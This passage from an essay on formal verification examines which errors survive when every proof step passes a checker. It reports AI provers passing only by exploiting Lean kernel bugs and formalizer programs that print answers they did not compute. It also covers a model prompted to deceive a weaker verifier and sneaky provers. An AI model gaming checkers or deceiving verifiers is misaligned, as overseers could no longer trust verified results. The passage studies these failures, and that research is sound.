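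Supporters of strict formats can reply that a format need not cover the whole argument. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean but leaves questions of meaning to people. Whenever a statement has more than one possible reading, the system stops and asks the author which is right. It also leaves the author to make any repair that could change what the paper claims.

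The same division is possible outside pure mathematics. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, report that their AI system helped physicists turn part of a security argument for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys using quantum signals, from an informal derivation into a proof that Lean could check. In a separate project on classical cryptography, the system exposed a subtle gap in an informal argument. A formal proof about quantum key distribution can establish that security follows from stated assumptions about the equipment, but engineers still have to test whether a real device meets them.

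A partial format helps most when it covers the doubtful steps. In the red car case, a program could confirm the multiplication, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the witnesses had talked to each other.

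## Which errors remain when every step passes

An exact checker rejects any step that breaks a rule, so if a wrong argument passes, the error must be in something the checker doesn't test. The red car argument has such an error if the witnesses are not independent. People disagree about whether a format removes errors or only moves them into the parts of an argument that the checker doesn't test.

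Five kinds of error can survive when every step passes:

- a false premise
- a formal statement that does not mean what the question meant
- an omitted case
- a slot filled without evidence
- a fault in the checker itself

### Premises and cases outside the proof

Two of these errors turned up in lean-zip, a formally verified program for handling ZIP archives. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes testing it with malformed files. One fault was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proofs rested on the false premise that the runtime works correctly. The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which mishandled certain files. Nobody had written a specification for that case, so no proof covered it. In a Hacker News discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), one reader correctly objected that the tests had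 found no error in the proven code itself.

Any proof that an AI system is safe has a similar gap. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that such a proof is about a model of how the system runs. The proof applies to the deployed system only if the model includes everything that system can do, and no proof checker can establish this.

Some false premises are easy to find. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that if a file already contains a claim as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the claim by citing it. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so a verifier can compare that list with the axioms it allows. It is much harder to check a premise taken from common sense, like those that Feng and colleagues' system added to arguments about tax law.

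### How often translation changes the meaning

*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a program can check. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that Lean offers no guarantee against false statements written by people or AI tools.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translation changes a statement's meaning. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well formed. Two language models graded the meaning of each translation that compiled, and it passed only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

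An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and 131 of them passed the test. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook.

One of the 54 omits a case. The textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation, but it does not contain the identity.

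A sound checker would never accept a proof of that translation, because the translation is false, but it could still lead to errors if a prover were allowed to assume it. Mistranslations that make a claim trivially true are more dangerous, because a prover can prove them immediately. The other systems in the study produced many of these, including statements that are true by their form alone and statements with conditions that nothing can meet.

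The same study offers the most direct evidence on whether a checker removes errors or moves them. The table compares GPT-5.2 without tools to GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages, which the model could use to revise a translation until it compiled.

| Result, out of 227 statements | Without error messages | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled and passed the test of meaning | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but failed the test | 9 | 76 |
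| Did not compile | 173 | 24 |

The error messages reduced the total number of failures from 182 to 100 but raised the number that Lean could not detect from 9 to 76. The graders were probably wrong about some of these undetected failures.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only grader, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other language models reviewed the rejections more closely and attributed only four to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Astra and Opus 5.5 may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Even so, newer models seem to mistranslate textbook statements much less often.

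As errors become rarer, a fallible grader becomes less useful for finding them. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the ones it rejects are actually bad. If only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%, and a person who checks the rejections will mostly find good translations.

Research mathematics is harder to translate. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) had a model write statements for existing Lean projects. Training on Lean code from such projects raised the share that agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%. The other 61% differed in meaning from one particular formalization, so they are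 not necessarily all errors.

### A correct proof of something else

A formal proof may not follow the written argument, even when the main theorem is translated correctly. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled even though the argument they submitted was wrong.

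Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which consists of a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the lemma as written. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

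Resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is provably harder than the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program eventually stops. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary ones.

### Formalizers that solve the problem themselves

A *formalizer* is a language model that translates a problem into a formal program and leaves the search for an answer to a solver, as in Ramírez and Alvarez's system for ordering problems. The solver's guarantee is useful only if the program leaves the search to the solver. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles, and examined the reasoning the models wrote before their programs.

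They call a passage of reasoning *solver-like* if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. In their toy example, Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The formalizer's job is to write these conditions in a formal language. If it also finds a seating that works, such as Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3, it is doing the solver's job.

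Solver-like passages appeared in 85% of the attempts and took up 24% of the reasoning tokens. They were usually wasted effort, because the program then computed the answer independently. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the earlier reasoning, and 47 of these only printed an answer they had not computed. Those 47 programs filled the required slot but gave no evidence for the answer. Forty of them came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one set of meeting-planning problems, so the rate may be very different for other models and problems.

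Testing only a program's output cannot detect that the program copied its answer from the earlier reasoning if that answer is right. All 26 programs that printed a right answer from the earlier reasoning passed. When the earlier answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found the right answer. Independent search is only a partial safeguard, because 37 of those 84 programs reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning.

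Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced solver-like reasoning by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues changed the format instead, replacing the names, times and other values with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. On two sets of scheduling problems, this cut solver-like reasoning by 97% without reducing accuracy. A model that is never given the values cannot print an answer based on them, so here the format removed an error instead of moving it elsewhere. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure.

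A language model assigned the labels and agreed with a person's blind labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The study left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 because their developers show at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Faults in the checker

Lean's kernel, the small trusted core that checks every proof, can contain a *soundness bug*, which lets someone prove a contradiction and therefore anything. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof had no missing steps but relied on a kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

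Running a second, independently written checker helps, but not always. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an outside checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. In another case Lean describes, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel.

AI systems have become good at finding such bugs. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, an OpenAI model helped find one kernel bug, and adversarial testing with AI found three more. Provers can also benefit from a bug without being asked to look for one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* identifies at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, that passed only because of a fault in an older version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) audited accepted proofs for the same fault and discarded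 four at one search budget and eight at another. One party to a wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects more of this, because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that formal proof only moves the problem of trust, because anyone who relies on the kernel must also trust the compiler that built it and the operating system that runs it. This is true, but every proof relies on these same components. Once developers repair a fault in one of them, they can recheck all the old proofs and the fault cannot affect new ones, but nobody can repair a human reader's lapses of attention in this way.

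### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a checker, whether a person or a language model, wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, and the mistakes are independent. A correct proof with 30 steps passes with probability

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the checker rejects about 26% of such proofs. Now suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps, and a prover needs to get just one bad step accepted. With 100 independent tries, the prover succeeds with probability

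1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a second independent checker with the same error rates also had to accept every step, the prover's chance of success would fall from 63% to about 1%, but the share of correct proofs rejected would rise from 26% to 45%. Two language models are also unlikely to make errors independently. In the study of textbook translations, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring its approval changed few results.

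The 63% figure assumes that tries are independent, so the true risk could be lower or higher. If a checker always rejects a certain bad step, retrying that step adds no risk. But a prover in training learns which bad steps get through and submits more of them, which raises the risk above 63%.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc derive guarantees for a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the chance that the person does so. The false claim then passes with probability at most

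1 − c(1 − q)

because in the worst case it passes every check that the person gets wrong. Even a perfect test, with q = 0, can therefore let a false claim through with probability 1 − c.

In one example, a person has to check a claimed product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but if the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. Using five easier random checks instead reduces that limit to 3.3%, but also lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product from 93.8% to 91.1%.

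Random checks are less practical when an error could be in any of many places. Suppose a schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the reviewer carries out 90% of the checks correctly. To keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks. If every mistake by the reviewer led to a rejection, a correct schedule would almost never pass that many. All these reliability figures are assumptions, because the study had no human reviewers.

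The experiments used language models as verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 hard science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its arguments. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment on Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers and only 25% of its true ones. The verifier's error rate therefore depends heavily on the subject, and a rate measured on easier questions may be far too low for harder ones.

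An exact rule checker rejects an invalid inference no matter how many times it is resubmitted. Some exact verifiers use random questions, which gives them a known and very small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a prover that claims two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8 million. Even with 100 tries at the whole test, the prover's chance of passing at least once would be only about 1 in 84,000.

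A designer can therefore write a complete list of threats, like the one for PROOF-R1, only for the part of an argument that an exact checker handles.

### A short part to inspect, or the hardest part

Supporters of strict formats can argue that the remaining errors are in places where people can look for them. A person who trusts the checker can skip all 76,000 lines of the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis and read only the statement it proves and the definitions that statement uses. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalized part of statistical learning theory, reports a case where this kind of reading worked. Three false statements had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

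Critics can reply that the remaining errors are the hardest to see. One of the three human reviewers gave the flawed matrix translation 10 out of 10. Any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on a set of rejected translations, mostly from the same agent. The majority also approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong, one of which had dropped a condition without which the statement is false. Critics could also point to the equations in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments that didn't match the words, and to Opus's misjudgments of evidence it had already found.

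The supporters' argument is strongest in established areas of mathematics, where a long proof can support a short statement built from familiar definitions. It is weaker in law and medicine, where the premises make up much of the argument and a program can check only how they fit together.

A more direct test would be to train deceptive provers in several formats against the same verifier and count the wrong arguments it accepts in each. None of these experiments did this. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky provers but did not vary the format. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc used a single format and only prompted their prover to deceive.
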